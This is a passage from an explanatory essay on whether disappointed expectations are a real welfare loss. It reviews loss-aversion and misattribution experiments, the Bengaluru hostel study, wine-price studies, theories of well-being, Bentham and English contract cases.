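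Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, instead measured the price people put on an object. Students drew a marble from a bag for either a 10% or a 70% chance of winning a water bottle. After the draw, Smith asked the winners how little they would accept for their bottle and the losers how much they would pay for one, using a procedure that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. A higher chance of winning should have made people more attached to the bottle, whether or not they won it. Students with the 70% chance valued the bottle slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Owning the bottle had a large effect, although Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that the two effects will be similar in size.

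Smith notes that this test depends on the students still comparing their result with the odds they had before the draw. They knew the result by the time they set a price, so the old odds may have stopped mattering. The experiments rest on the delicate assumption that participants take on a new expectation within minutes of learning the odds but, in Smith's design, also hold on to it for some minutes after learning that it was wrong.

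Other studies of prices are similarly unclear. In a second experiment, with 112 people, Ericson and Fuster found that participants who had been more likely to keep a mug asked $0.38 more for it, which was statistically significant only in some analyses. The replication by Camerer and colleagues, with 262 people, found a difference of $0.95. Later accounts disagree about how strong that evidence is. Heffetz gives the probability of such a result arising by chance as 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give it as 0.005. (This Rutledge is not the author of the happiness study.)

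Their own experiment varied the price people expected instead of their chance of keeping the object. Participants in Australia received a mug and had a 90% chance of having to sell it, for 10 cents in one group and for $6 in the other. They also stated the lowest price they would accept if they were free to choose. Someone who expects $6 should find it more painful to end up with no money, and so accept less. The $6 group did state lower prices, by between $0.79 and $2.06, but the difference was not statistically significant.

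Choices between gambles give the theory more support. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, reports two experiments in which people became attached to gambles, much as people in other experiments became attached to mugs. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts this pattern, unlike models that use a single average as the reference point.

### People who weigh gains more heavily

Almost all of these tests assumed that everyone is loss averse. If some people give more weight to gains than to losses, the theory predicts that they will react to a change in expectations in the opposite way. Their reactions could cancel out everyone else's, making it look as though expectations have no effect.

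Goette, Sprenger and colleagues first developed this idea in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2020). The latest version, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026), combines the original swapping experiment with a new one on work. In both experiments, the researchers estimated each person's λ and then changed what she could expect. A person with a λ below 1 is "gain-seeking" but still dislikes a shortfall. If Ana's λ were 0.5, getting a 6 when she expected an 8 would give her a total of 5 instead of 2.

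In the work experiment, 500 students at the University of California, San Diego, chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, regardless of how much they transcribed. This fixed payment was usually nothing in the "low" condition and usually $20 in the "high" condition.

In the swapping experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn received one of two objects and could ask to exchange it for the other. In the low condition, they always got what they asked for. In the high condition, people who asked to keep their object had a 50% chance of having to swap it anyway. Asking to keep it was therefore a gamble, while asking to swap guaranteed them the other object. Loss-averse people should want to avoid the gamble, and gain-seeking people should like it.

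Applying the researchers' formulas to two values of λ shows how sharply the predictions differ:

| | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of transcribing another line, low condition | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Value of transcribing another line, high condition | 14 cents | 8 cents |
| Keeps an object worth at least this much relative to the other, low condition | 1 times | 1 times |
| Keeps an object worth at least this much relative to the other, high condition | 3 times | 0.6 times |

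The researchers estimated that 29% of the 453 students whose attitudes they could estimate in the work experiment were gain-seeking, as were 24% of participants in the swapping experiment. These classifications are uncertain for individuals. Half of the 453 students had estimates that were statistically indistinguishable from equal weight on gains and losses.

The swapping experiment gives the proposal its clearest support, because people's reactions to a change in the odds depended on their λ. The estimates imply that moving from the low to the high condition makes someone with a λ of 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to ask for a swap, and someone with a λ of 2 about 10 percentage points more likely. These opposite reactions don't show up in the average, since 38% of people asked to swap in both conditions.

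The researchers estimated λ from how much people said they preferred the object they had been given, so their estimates could reflect taste, such as a liking for mugs. But the second stage used a different pair of objects, assigned at random, so liking the first object should not have predicted the results of that stage. The main results also appeared separately in the original 2015 sample of 607 people and in a pre-registered sample of 417 people whom the same team tested in 2018.

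The work experiment fits the theory less well. Students planned about 26% more work in the high condition, and the increase was generally larger for those with a higher λ, though the correlation was only 0.18. The theory predicts that gain-seeking students would plan less work in the high condition, but on average they planned slightly more. In the swapping experiment, the estimated reaction changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, rather than at 1 as the theory predicts. Campos-Mercade and colleagues say that noisy measurement could explain these discrepancies. They also accept that the theory may be incomplete, and that attention, anchoring or attachment to the status quo may affect behaviour alongside expectations.

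Rutledge and colleagues also measured each participant's loss aversion, and people with more of it did not consistently react more strongly to the expected price. Only 6% of their participants were gain-seeking, so opposite reactions are unlikely to have hidden much of an effect in that experiment. The proposal may explain why some earlier averages were close to zero, but it doesn't explain every weak result. Researchers have registered a plan for a new test, *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence*, in which people decide whether a better lottery is worth some extra work while the experimenters vary a payment that both lotteries share.

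### Why this doesn't settle whether Ana lost anything

This evidence makes it likely that Ana feels worse than Ben about the same 6 and that she is more likely to leave the firm, but the size of either effect is much less clear. To calculate her total from Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, we would need her λ for services, and a λ measured elsewhere may not help. The students in San Diego also chose between lotteries, and the λ estimated from those choices correlated at only 0.09 with the λ estimated from their work. The λ from the lotteries also did not predict how they responded to changed expectations.

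Even an accurate λ would describe only Ana's choices, and those choices may give disappointment the wrong weight. A student who keeps counting zeros until she has earned exactly 7 euros gives up part of her afternoon to avoid a possible disappointment. An experimenter could not tell from her decision whether she had correctly forecast how long the disappointment would last.

The eBay users' decisions are ambiguous too. In the model that Backus and colleagues use, a disappointing loss makes a bidder expect less from future auctions. This could be because losing really was unpleasant or because she misjudged the site. The next section describes experiments in which people misjudge a task after a surprise, so the second explanation is worth taking seriously.

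Studies of feelings partly avoid these problems because they show that a shortfall is unpleasant without relying on anyone's choices. To conclude that it is also a welfare loss, we must also assume that feeling worse makes a person's life go worse, which measuring feelings can't establish.

The football study shows that disappointment can matter even if we reject that premise. If a disappointed fan attacks someone, the victim is harmed whether or not the fan's disappointment is itself a loss, and that harm is a reason to prevent the disappointment. Similarly, a firm might try to spare Ana a disappointment to keep her as a customer, without taking a view on whether it made her worse off.

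## Does disappointment make people misjudge quality?

If Ana mistakes her disappointment for bad service, she may stop using the firm. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong model this error, called misattribution, and show how large her mistake would be and how it would change with experience.

The model builds on a familiar idea in psychology, that people often mistake a temporary influence on their experience for a lasting property of the thing they experienced. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, cite an experiment by Haggag and colleagues (2019), in which people valued an unfamiliar drink more if they had been thirsty when they first tried it. People might similarly mistake the effect of surprise for the quality of the thing itself.

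### Working backwards from a feeling

In Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong's model, a person first feels the total utility of an experience. With η at 1 and λ at 2, Ana feels a 2 and Ben feels an 8, as before. Each knows how good the experience felt, but not how much of that feeling came from the service. This assumption is reasonable for meals, jobs and services, because people learn how much they like them mainly by trying them.

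The person then works backwards from the feeling to the quality of the service. To get this right, she would have to use the true weight of gain-loss utility, which is 1. Someone who misattributes uses a smaller weight. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that the weight is 0.5. Each of them looks for the quality q that would explain the total they felt:

- Ana expected 8 and felt a 2, so q + 0.5 × 2 × (q − 8) = 2, which gives q = 5.
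- Ben expected 4 and felt an 8, so q + 0.5 × (q − 4) = 8, which gives q ≈ 6.7.

Both received a 6. Ana underrates the service by half of her shortfall, and Ben overrates it by a third of his surplus. Her error is larger because losses weigh more than gains, so there is more feeling for her to misattribute. The errors grow as the believed weight falls:

| Believed weight of gain-loss utility | Quality Ana infers | Quality Ben infers |
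|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 |

Ana feels a 2 and Ben feels an 8 in every row. Ana's disappointment lowers her total utility by 4 whatever she concludes about the service, while her error in judging its quality can be anything from 0 to 4. If someone explained that her high hopes caused the disappointment, she might change her opinion of the firm, but the visit would have been just as unpleasant.

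The views that disappointment is a real loss and that it is an error can therefore both be partly right. In this model, the error depends on the feeling, because if gain-loss utility had no weight, Ana would have no disappointment to mistake for bad service. So evidence of misattribution is also some evidence that the feeling exists.

The error can cause a further loss by leading to worse choices. Suppose a rival firm reliably offers a service worth 5.5, and Ana judges the first firm only by her impression of that visit. She will switch and get 0.5 less intrinsic utility every time. Even someone who gives disappointment no weight in welfare should count this loss.

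### Learning from repeated visits

In the model, people update their beliefs about a firm after each visit using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior beliefs with new evidence. Their only mistake is to use the quality they inferred instead of the quality they received.

To see what follows, take a customer who expects a 6 and gives that expectation as much weight as one visit. She then has two visits, worth 4 and 8. An unbiased customer would end with an estimate of 6 regardless of the order. For a customer who believes that the weight of gain-loss utility is 0.5, the order matters:

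| Order of visits | Estimate after one visit | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 8, then 4 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

After starting with an 8, she expects 7.3, so the 4 disappoints her more than it would have at first. A good early visit raises the standard for later ones, which reduces its own influence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong prove that once beliefs are reasonably settled, a recent gain has more influence than an earlier gain, and a recent loss more than an earlier loss. As visits accumulate, any single early visit eventually has almost none of the influence it should have. A firm could exploit this by saving its best service for last.

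Customers who learn in this way also tend to give up too soon. Suppose the customer in the example leaves any firm she thinks is worth less than 5. After a first visit worth 4, her estimate is 4.5 and she leaves. An unbiased customer would estimate exactly 5, so she would return and receive the 8. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong prove that a person who misattributes never gives up later than an unbiased learner, and sometimes gives up earlier, unless her misattribution is very strong compared with her confidence in her starting beliefs. They suggest that this could help explain why people in poor countries sometimes adopt a useful technology, such as an improved cooking stove, and then abandon it. They acknowledge other proposed explanations, including selective attention and reading too much into a few experiences.

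More experience corrects some of these errors. If the firm always provides service worth 6, Ana's expectation will move towards 6, her disappointments will shrink, and she will eventually judge the service correctly. But a variable service continues to surprise her. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, which still averages 6. With a believed weight of 0.5, her estimate settles at about 5.76. She then remembers each 10 as about 11.4 and each 2 as about 0.1, and these average 5.76, so further visits don't change her estimate. If it fell lower, the good visits would surprise her more and it would rise again.

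The pessimism is worse for more variable services. If the service were equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, her estimate would settle at about 5.88. A client comparing two firms that are equally fast on average will likewise conclude that the more erratic one is slower. These errors are small, but the error for the service worth 2 or 10 grows to 0.8 if the customer ignores gain-loss utility entirely. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong also prove that someone can undervalue an option by any amount if it is variable enough.

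All of this long-run pessimism comes from loss aversion. If the customer weighed gains and losses equally, she would overrate good visits as much as she underrated bad ones, and her long-run estimate would be correct.

### A coin toss and an annoying noise

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch ran two experiments to test whether people misattribute surprise. In the first, people recruited online listened to recorded book reviews of about 20 seconds each and classified them as positive or negative. Some heard only the review, while others also heard a noise that combined a fork scraping a record with a high-pitched tone. The noise made the task less pleasant but did not prevent them from doing it.

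The researchers varied what people expected. One group knew their task from the start and never heard about the other version. Another group listened to a sample of the noise, then tossed a digital coin to find out which version they would get. A third group received the same instructions but had a 99% chance of getting one particular version. Everyone then classified eight reviews.

At least eight hours later, the participants returned and said how many more reviews they would classify for each of five payments between $0.50 and $2.50. A random draw determined whether they then did the work and received the money. By then they all knew which version they would face. Someone who had correctly separated the task from the surprise should have been equally willing to do it however she had been assigned to it.

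Their answers differed according to what they had originally expected. These are the average numbers of reviews they were willing to classify, across all five payments:

| How people learned their task | Quiet task | Noisy task |
|---|---|---|
| Knew from the start | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| 99% chance | 24.2 | 21.4 |
| Coin toss | 28.6 | 17.6 |

At the highest payment, people who got the quiet task by coin toss were 20% more willing to work than those who had known they would get it, while people who got the noisy task by coin toss were 25% less willing than those who had known. To get people to classify 25 reviews, an employer would have to pay $0.20 more for the noisy task than for the quiet one if workers had known their task from the start, but $1.10 more if a coin toss had decided it.

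The paper's introduction lists 866 participants, but according to the results section, 886 completed the first session, and 803 of them were included in the main analysis.

The group with a 99% chance helps to rule out the possibility that the noisy version seemed especially bad to the coin-toss group just because they knew a quiet version existed. The 99% group knew this too, but the coin-toss group still differed from them on both tasks. Both differences were statistically significant, but only narrowly.

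A bad mood after losing the toss would have had to last many hours to explain the results. Half of the participants took more than about 11.5 hours to return, and this half averaged nearly 24 hours. Their answers followed a similar pattern, although the smaller sample made the results less certain. The researchers also found no consistent pattern in who failed to return.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch could not fully rule out that people were still comparing their task with the one the coin might have given them. If reference points adjusted this slowly, and people felt gains and losses in effort but not in money, they could have made the same choices without any mistaken belief. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because other experiments suggest that reference points for small stakes change within minutes. Their participants also seem to have absorbed the 50% chance within moments,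 which is hard to reconcile with Heffetz's proposal that a belief needs time to sink in.

The researchers had recruited the 99% group a month after the others, so in 2021 they repeated the experiment with all the groups randomised together. They analysed 796 people. Those who got the quiet task by coin toss were again significantly more willing to work than the 99% group. Those who got the noisy task by coin toss were less willing, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined the two rounds, both differences were significant.

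The second experiment followed the same people over two sessions. The researchers recruited 87 Harvard students to transcribe handwritten Greek or Russian letters while wearing headphones. In the first session, each student tossed a real coin to decide whether the headphones would be silent or play the noise, completed five transcriptions, and said how many more she would do for various payments. A week later, 71 of the students completed a second session with the same version of the task, this time knowing what to expect.

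On average, students with silent headphones were willing to do 7.5 fewer transcriptions in the second week than in the first, while students with the noise were willing to do 4.3 more. Misattribution predicts both changes, because the elation or disappointment from the coin toss had affected students' experience of the first session but not the second. If students had separated the surprise from the task, their answers should have stayed the same or moved in the opposite direction.

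Perhaps the students were rewarding the experimenter for good luck and punishing her for bad luck. To explain both experiments, this urge would have to last more than eight hours but be gone within a week. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch add that if the urge had simply faded, the noisy task should still have been less popular in the second week. But students were about equally willing to do either version, which would make sense if those with silent headphones were now disappointed by a task they had remembered as better than it was. With 71 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the tasks.

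The two experiments provide good evidence that surprise distorts later judgements of a task, and each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. The evidence for long-run pessimism is much weaker. It is predicted only if bad surprises distort judgements more than good ones. A rough calculation from the first experiment suggests that bad surprises distorted judgements more than twice as much, and that people almost completely ignored the influence of surprise. But neither the repeat of that experiment nor the one with students showed such a difference, and nobody in these studies did the tasks often enough to test what people believe after long experience.

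### Better hostels, less satisfied residents

The housing improvements in India mentioned earlier offer a test outside the laboratory. Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Xu (2023), in *Hostel Takeover*, studied 80 hostels in Bengaluru that housed about 7,500 garment workers. The workers' employer had decided to hand over management of the hostels to a non-profit organisation. The non-profit took over the hostels linked to ten randomly chosen factories in April 2016 and the rest in September, so the researchers could compare the two groups over about five months.

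About two weeks before the April handover, the new managers held meetings to present their plans. Residents heard that the employer would pay for substantial improvements, including new kitchen, bath and toilet facilities. But spending rose only from about 1,325 to 1,500 rupees per resident per month, and most of the increase went on staff.

The hostels improved somewhat. Raters who didn't know which hostels had changed hands gave the new management higher scores for cleanliness, safety and sleeping areas. Across all measures, the improvement was 0.37 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yet the 598 residents surveyed in the hostels under new management were less satisfied than the 482 surveyed in hostels that had not yet changed hands. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to be "extremely satisfied" with their housing, and rated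 their lives about half a step lower on a ten-step ladder. Moderate psychological distress was 4.5 percentage points more common than in the unchanged hostels, where the rate was 1.9%.

These residents had experienced both the promises and the improvements, while the comparison group had experienced neither. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers looked at workers who had moved in after the April handover and had missed the meetings. According to *Housing Quality Improvements for Garment Workers in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the 117 newcomers in the improved hostels were 0.37 standard deviations more satisfied than the 112 newcomers in the unchanged ones. The improvements themselves therefore seem to have pleased people who had not expected more.

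The researchers proposed disappointment as the explanation only after seeing the surprising results; they had not set out to study expectations. They then interviewed 36 of the less satisfied residents, many of whom said the changes fell far short of what they had expected. These interviews help explain the discontent, but they can't show how common it was because the researchers chose people who were already less satisfied.

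Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong treat this as distorted perception, but Adhvaryu and colleagues interpret it as a loss of utility. The survey results described here fit the utility interpretation more directly, because they concern satisfaction and distress, and a resident could be miserable about a kitchen without misjudging its quality. Misattribution may still have played a part. Residents of the improved hostels were also less satisfied with their jobs and pay, although the handover concerned only their housing. Disappointment with the hostels could have lowered their opinion of the employer in general.

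But the residents might also have had a good reason to think less of their employer. Unlike Ana, who only made a forecast, they had been promised specific improvements that mostly did not happen. Some of their dissatisfaction may reflect a justified complaint rather than a mistake about the hostels or merely an unpleasant surprise.

### When high expectations raise a judgement

In Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong's model, high expectations make the same experience seem worse. Psychologists call this *contrast*, because the judgement moves away from the expectation. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong connect it with Oliver's marketing research (1977, 1980) on "disconfirmation", in which a product that departs from expectations seems to depart from them further than it does. But a judgement can also move towards the expectation, which psychologists call *assimilation*. A diner who has heard that a restaurant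 is superb may notice only what is good about her meal.

Experiments with wine show both effects. In *A reference-dependent model of the price-quality heuristic* (2014), Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga report three experiments at a winery. They propose that a high price leads people to expect a good wine. When the wine was good enough to meet that expectation, people liked it more at a higher price. When the wine was poor, they liked it less at a high price than at a low one.

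*Price Information Influences the Subjective Experience of Wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which people found a cheap wine more pleasant when the researchers gave it a falsely high price. A cheap wine isn't necessarily a poor one, so drinkers may not have noticed that it fell short of its supposed price. If they didn't, they had no reason to feel disappointed, and the finding is compatible with the winery result.

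We can't tell from the ratings whether those drinkers made a mistake. They may have misjudged an ordinary taste, or the price may have made the wine taste better to them. If it did taste better, they enjoyed it more, and the expectation changed its intrinsic utility. The running example rules this out by fixing the service at 6 for both Ana and Ben, but a real firm could not assume that expectations leave the experience itself unchanged.

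Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong show that their model can also produce something like assimilation if people overcorrect for their expectations. Suppose Ana and Ben believed that the weight of gain-loss utility was 2 when it was 1. Ana would blame too much of her unhappiness on her high hopes and infer a quality of 6.8. Ben would attribute too much of his pleasure to his low hopes and infer about 5.3. Their feelings would be the same as before, but now Ana would think better of the service than Ben would.

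It is not yet clear when to expect each effect. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found mainly contrast in their experiments, but regard the general question as open. Their theoretical paper cites a suggestion by Geers and Lassiter (1999) that contrast is more likely when people are strongly motivated to gather information, for example because a situation is unpredictable or important to them. The winery experiments suggest that the effect also depends on whether people can tell that something has fallen short. Ana therefore seems more likely to show contrast if she pays close attention to the service and its faults are easy to see.

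High expectations can also raise a person's opinion of a firm for a legitimate reason. If Ana's 8 came from reliable reviews, one visit shouldn't make her discard it. Suppose she and Ben both misattribute, with a believed weight of 0.5, and give their earlier beliefs as much weight as the visit. Ana's estimate of the firm is then halfway between 8 and 5, or 6.5, while Ben's is halfway between 4 and 6.7, or about 5.3. If the firm surveys them, Ana will rate that visit lower than Ben does but rate the firm's usual service higher.

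## Does disappointment count as harm on the main theories of well-being?

Even if Ana feels worse than Ben and judges the firm more harshly, whether her life went worse depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists believe that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Desire theorists believe that people do well when they get what they want. On objective-list theories, things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. All three camps can accept that the service itself is worth 6 to both customers, but they disagree about whether the shortfall takes anything away from Ana's 6.

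### How long the pain lasts

For a hedonist, Ana's disappointment counts as harm because it is unpleasant, and it would count just as much if she had been foolish to expect an 8. How much it counts depends on its strength and duration. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose measuring an experience by adding up the pleasure or pain of each moment, so a steady pain is twice as bad if it lasts twice as long.

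Kőszegi and Rabin's formula gives Ana's disappointment a value of 4 but doesn't account for how long it lasts. Suppose the service lasts an hour and gives her 6 units of pleasure, and her disappointment then starts at 4 units of pain an hour. If it halves every ten minutes, the pain adds up to about 1 unit, far less than the pleasure. If it halves only once a day, the pain adds up to about 138 units, or 23 times the pleasure. The happiness ratings from the gambling game suggest that small disappointments fade quickly, but they are poor evidence of how long someone stays disappointed about a spoiled holiday.

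People also mispredict how they will feel later. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a dose of a heroin substitute to be received at a set future time. Addicts who were craving a dose when they chose offered significantly more than those who were not, although their present state had no bearing on how they would feel when the dose arrived. If disappointment works similarly, someone who is still annoyed about one service will overestimate how much the next shortfall will hurt. A hedonist should therefore be wary of measuring Ana's loss by what she would give up to avoid it, though she would still lose something, just less than she thinks.

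### Which desire went unsatisfied?

A desire theorist needs to know what Ana wanted, and there are several possibilities:

| What the customer wanted | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| To receive an 8 | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| To have made a correct forecast | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| To do at least as well as the forecast | Unsatisfied | Satisfied |
| To avoid feeling disappointed | Unsatisfied | Satisfied |

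Ben would also have liked an 8, though he didn't expect one. So if the relevant desire is for better service, he and Ana missed out equally, and her expectation makes no difference. Their forecasts were also equally wrong. Only the last two desires give Ana a loss that Ben doesn't share.

To see which of those two matters, suppose Ana forgets her forecast before the service begins and feels no disappointment. If she wanted to do at least as well as she had forecast, that desire still goes unsatisfied, though she will never notice. An athlete with a target time might care about this, but few customers are likely to. More plausibly, Ana wants to avoid feeling disappointed. A desire theorist and a hedonist would then count much the same thing as harm, except that the desire theorist would weigh it by how much it matters to Ana.

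Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. Ana's disappointment could still count as a loss on this view, even though a well-informed Ana would have expected a 6. The actual Ana expected an 8, and someone who knew everything about her situation could want her to be spared the coming disappointment.

Ana might also have acted on her forecast. If she turned down a rival service worth 7 because she expected an 8, she is worse off by 1 on any of these theories. That loss comes from a bad decision based on a false belief, and she would suffer it even if she were cheerful about the result.

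### When the feeling fits the facts

On an objective-list theory, a brief disappointment matters little in itself. The feeling may count for something, since most such lists include pleasure, but other goods matter more. Disappointment matters more when it damages one of those goods. A disappointed football fan who attacks a relative harms their relationship as well as the relative. If Ana blames the service for a disappointment that her high hopes caused, she also ends up with a false belief about its quality, although knowing the quality of one firm's service is a very minor piece of knowledge.

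An objective-list theorist may still think that Ana is right to be disappointed. In *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death* (1999), the philosopher Kai Draper argues that disappointment is fitting when a person misses out on a good they had reason to expect. Nearly all of us would be better off with a magic lamp, for example, but nobody has reason to be disappointed at not owning one. On this view, Ana's disappointment is fitting if her 8 came from reliable reviews, but not if she picked the number on a whim.

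Whether a feeling is fitting is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Fitting disappointment responds to a loss, so it can't be what makes the event a loss. Unfitting disappointment may still ruin someone's evening, and a hedonist would count all of that unpleasantness as harm.

### Bentham and the English courts

Bentham was a hedonist, and his concern with disappointment went well beyond customary property. He writes in *Principles of the Civil Code* that every injury to people's expectations produces "a distinct, a peculiar evil", the pain of disappointed expectation. He later called the rule of avoiding such pain the "disappointment-preventing principle".

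Bentham complains that jurists hardly used the word "expectation" and followed the principle by instinct. He argues that disappointment does more than cause pain, because expectation lets people form a general plan of conduct and joins the separate moments of a life into a continuous whole. A farmer, for example, plants an orchard only if she expects to keep the fruit. The law article *Property's Morale* takes as its epigraph Bentham's remark that property is "nothing but a basis of expectation".

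Desire theorists and objective-list theorists can accept this second argument without sharing Bentham's hedonism, because people need secure expectations to carry out their plans and achieve anything that takes time. But the argument is about expectations that people organise their lives around, so it gives little reason to worry about a single disappointing service, unless such disappointments become so common that customers stop relying on what firms tell them.

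Bentham also limits the principle of security to events that depend on the law and to expectations that the law has created. He thinks legislators should work with the expectations people already have. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he says that everyone would understand and approve of a law that passed property to the nearest relations, because people naturally expect this, and that each exception makes the law harder to grasp. One difficulty is that the principle protects people in proportion to what they already expect. A child who has learned to expect nothing has no disappointment for a legislator to prevent, so the principle doesn't help her, however badly off she is.

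Kuklin, in *The Plausibility of Legally Protecting Reasonable Expectations*, reports that numerous courts and commentators treat expectations as central to many legal doctrines. But a court can protect an expectation without compensating anyone for hurt feelings, for instance by awarding the money a person would have earned if a contract had been kept. English courts traditionally refused to compensate people for the disappointment itself, except when the purpose of the contract was enjoyment.

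In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a solicitor paid £63.45 for a two-week Christmas holiday in Switzerland. The brochure promised a house party and lively evenings, but in the second week he was the only guest. The trial judge awarded him about half the price. The Court of Appeal raised this to £125, about twice the price, because he had lost the enjoyment he was promised as well as some of the value of the holiday.

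In *Farley v Skinner* (2001), a man buying a house in the country specifically asked his surveyor to check for aircraft noise. The surveyor said it was unlikely to be a serious problem. After moving in, the buyer found that planes waiting to land at Gatwick often circled nearby. The trial judge found that the house was worth what he had paid even with the noise, but awarded him £10,000 for the discomfort. The House of Lords upheld the award, ruling that such damages are available when peace of mind is an important object of the contract, even if it is not the sole object.

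These judges treated lost enjoyment as a real loss that the market price need not reflect. This gives some support to the idea that such feelings matter, but both claimants had been let down by someone who owed them something better. If Ana's 8 had come from a friend's enthusiastic description, she could not rely on either case. The aircraft noise would also have bothered the house buyer if he had known about it from the start, which means much of his loss did not depend on a comparison with what he had expected.

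### A misprint

Suppose a typing error on a review site raises Ana's expectation from 8 to 10, while the service is still a 6. With η at 1 and λ at 2, her total under Kőszegi and Rabin's formula falls from 2 to −2, which is worse than the 0 she would have had if she had never heard of the firm. It seems strange that a wrong digit on a web page could make so much difference to how well someone's life goes.

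A hedonist can reply that clerical errors often cause real suffering. If a hospital mixes up two patients' test results, the healthy patient may have a terrible weekend, and nobody would tell her afterwards that it wasn't really terrible because the cause was a mix-up. This seems right to me about the feeling, but it is less convincing as a defence of the −2. To accept that number, we must believe that Ana's disappointment outweighed everything good about the service, and the formula gives no evidence that it did.

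### A free ticket that is worth less than nothing

The formula has an even odder consequence for gifts. Suppose the firm offers Ana a free raffle ticket with a 25% chance of a prize worth 8, and the draw is a month away. She must decide now and will be used to the odds by the time of the draw, so Kőszegi and Rabin's choice-acclimating equilibrium applies. Let η be 1 and λ be 3, to match the conventional estimate of loss aversion:

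- The average prize is 25% of 8, or 2.
- There is a 3/16 chance that she wins and compares the prize with nothing. This gain of 8 adds 1.5 on average.
- There is a 3/16 chance that she gets nothing and compares it with the prize. This loss of 8 counts three times, so it subtracts 4.5 on average.

The total is −1. For a prize worth x it is −0.125x, so Ana should refuse the ticket, although the worst it can do is leave her with nothing. In general, Kőszegi and Rabin show that a free chance p of winning x adds px[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)] to a person's utility. For a prize of 8 and η at 1, this gives:

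| Chance of winning | Average prize | Value if λ = 2 | Value if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.64 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When λ is 3, the worst possible ticket is one with a 25% chance of winning. The running example sets λ at 2, the highest level at which no free ticket has a negative value. Masatlioglu and Raymond note that many applications of reference-dependent models set λ at 2 or more, so the problem isn't limited to extreme values.

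Kőszegi and Rabin admit that refusing such a ticket may seem counterintuitive, but they think the preference has some basis. They cite Frederick and Loewenstein's (1999) suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off by making it harder to bear staying in prison. They also cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) in which people valued some gambles less than their worst possible outcome.

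Most people take free raffle tickets, but this is weak evidence that the tickets do no harm because, as Kőszegi and Rabin point out, people may not foresee that expecting a gain will make its absence hurt. The ticket's value also depends on when Ana learns of the offer. If the firm surprised her with the ticket just before the draw, she would compare her result with getting nothing, and the ticket would be worth 4 to her. If she knew that a last-minute offer was coming, she would be like the shoe shopper who can't resist a sale, and her total would be −1 again.

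This result is partly due to the straight-line formula, which multiplies the harm along with the prize, so a 25% chance of something a million times better is a million times worse. In their numerical examples, Kőszegi and Rabin instead make gain-loss utility grow with the square root of the gain or loss. Under that formula, with losses still counting three times as much as gains, Ana's ticket is worth 0.25x − 0.375√x, where x is the prize. A prize of 8 makes the ticket worth about 0.94, and only prizes below 2.25 give it a negative value.

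Gul's model avoids the problem, because its weighted average of a lottery's outcomes can never be lower than the worst outcome. With β at 2, Ana's ticket is worth 0.8. So in this model, no degree of aversion to disappointment would make a person refuse a gift. But the model can't show that raising someone's hopes never leaves them worse off, because it doesn't measure feelings.

The example is therefore a strong objection to using the straight-line formula to measure welfare, especially for large prizes, but a much weaker objection to wanting to avoid false hope. A hedonist should accept that some free chances are harmful if the disappointment is bad enough. An objective-list theorist will probably say that the ticket was harmless and that Ana would be silly to refuse it.

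### What choices cannot reveal

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never prove that something would make a person worse off. They show that any pattern of choices is consistent with any situation being the one that makes her happiest, even if she is perfectly rational and we have unlimited data. If they are right, an economist who saw Ana refuse the ticket could not take this alone as proof that it would have made her worse off.

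A person's choices reveal what she prefers within a situation, but not how happy she is to be in it. Someone who always shares her money when she has the chance may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because refusing would make her feel guilty, and be happier if nobody gave her the opportunity. Her choices would be the same in both cases. Letting her choose whether to have the opportunity may not help, since turning it down could make her feel just as guilty.

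Kőszegi and Rabin say that similar problems arise when beliefs affect happiness directly. They imagine a person who cares whether a film star has checked into a drug clinic. Suppose her happiness rises in proportion to how likely she thinks the rumour is, from 0 if she is sure it is false to 10 if she is sure it is true. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is true, not knowing gives her 3. Finding out gives her a 30% chance of 10 and a 70% chance of 0, which also averages 3. If the news would upset her by the same amount, both figures are −3. Either way, she doesn't mind whether she finds out, so we can't infer from her choices about information whether she hopes the rumour is true.

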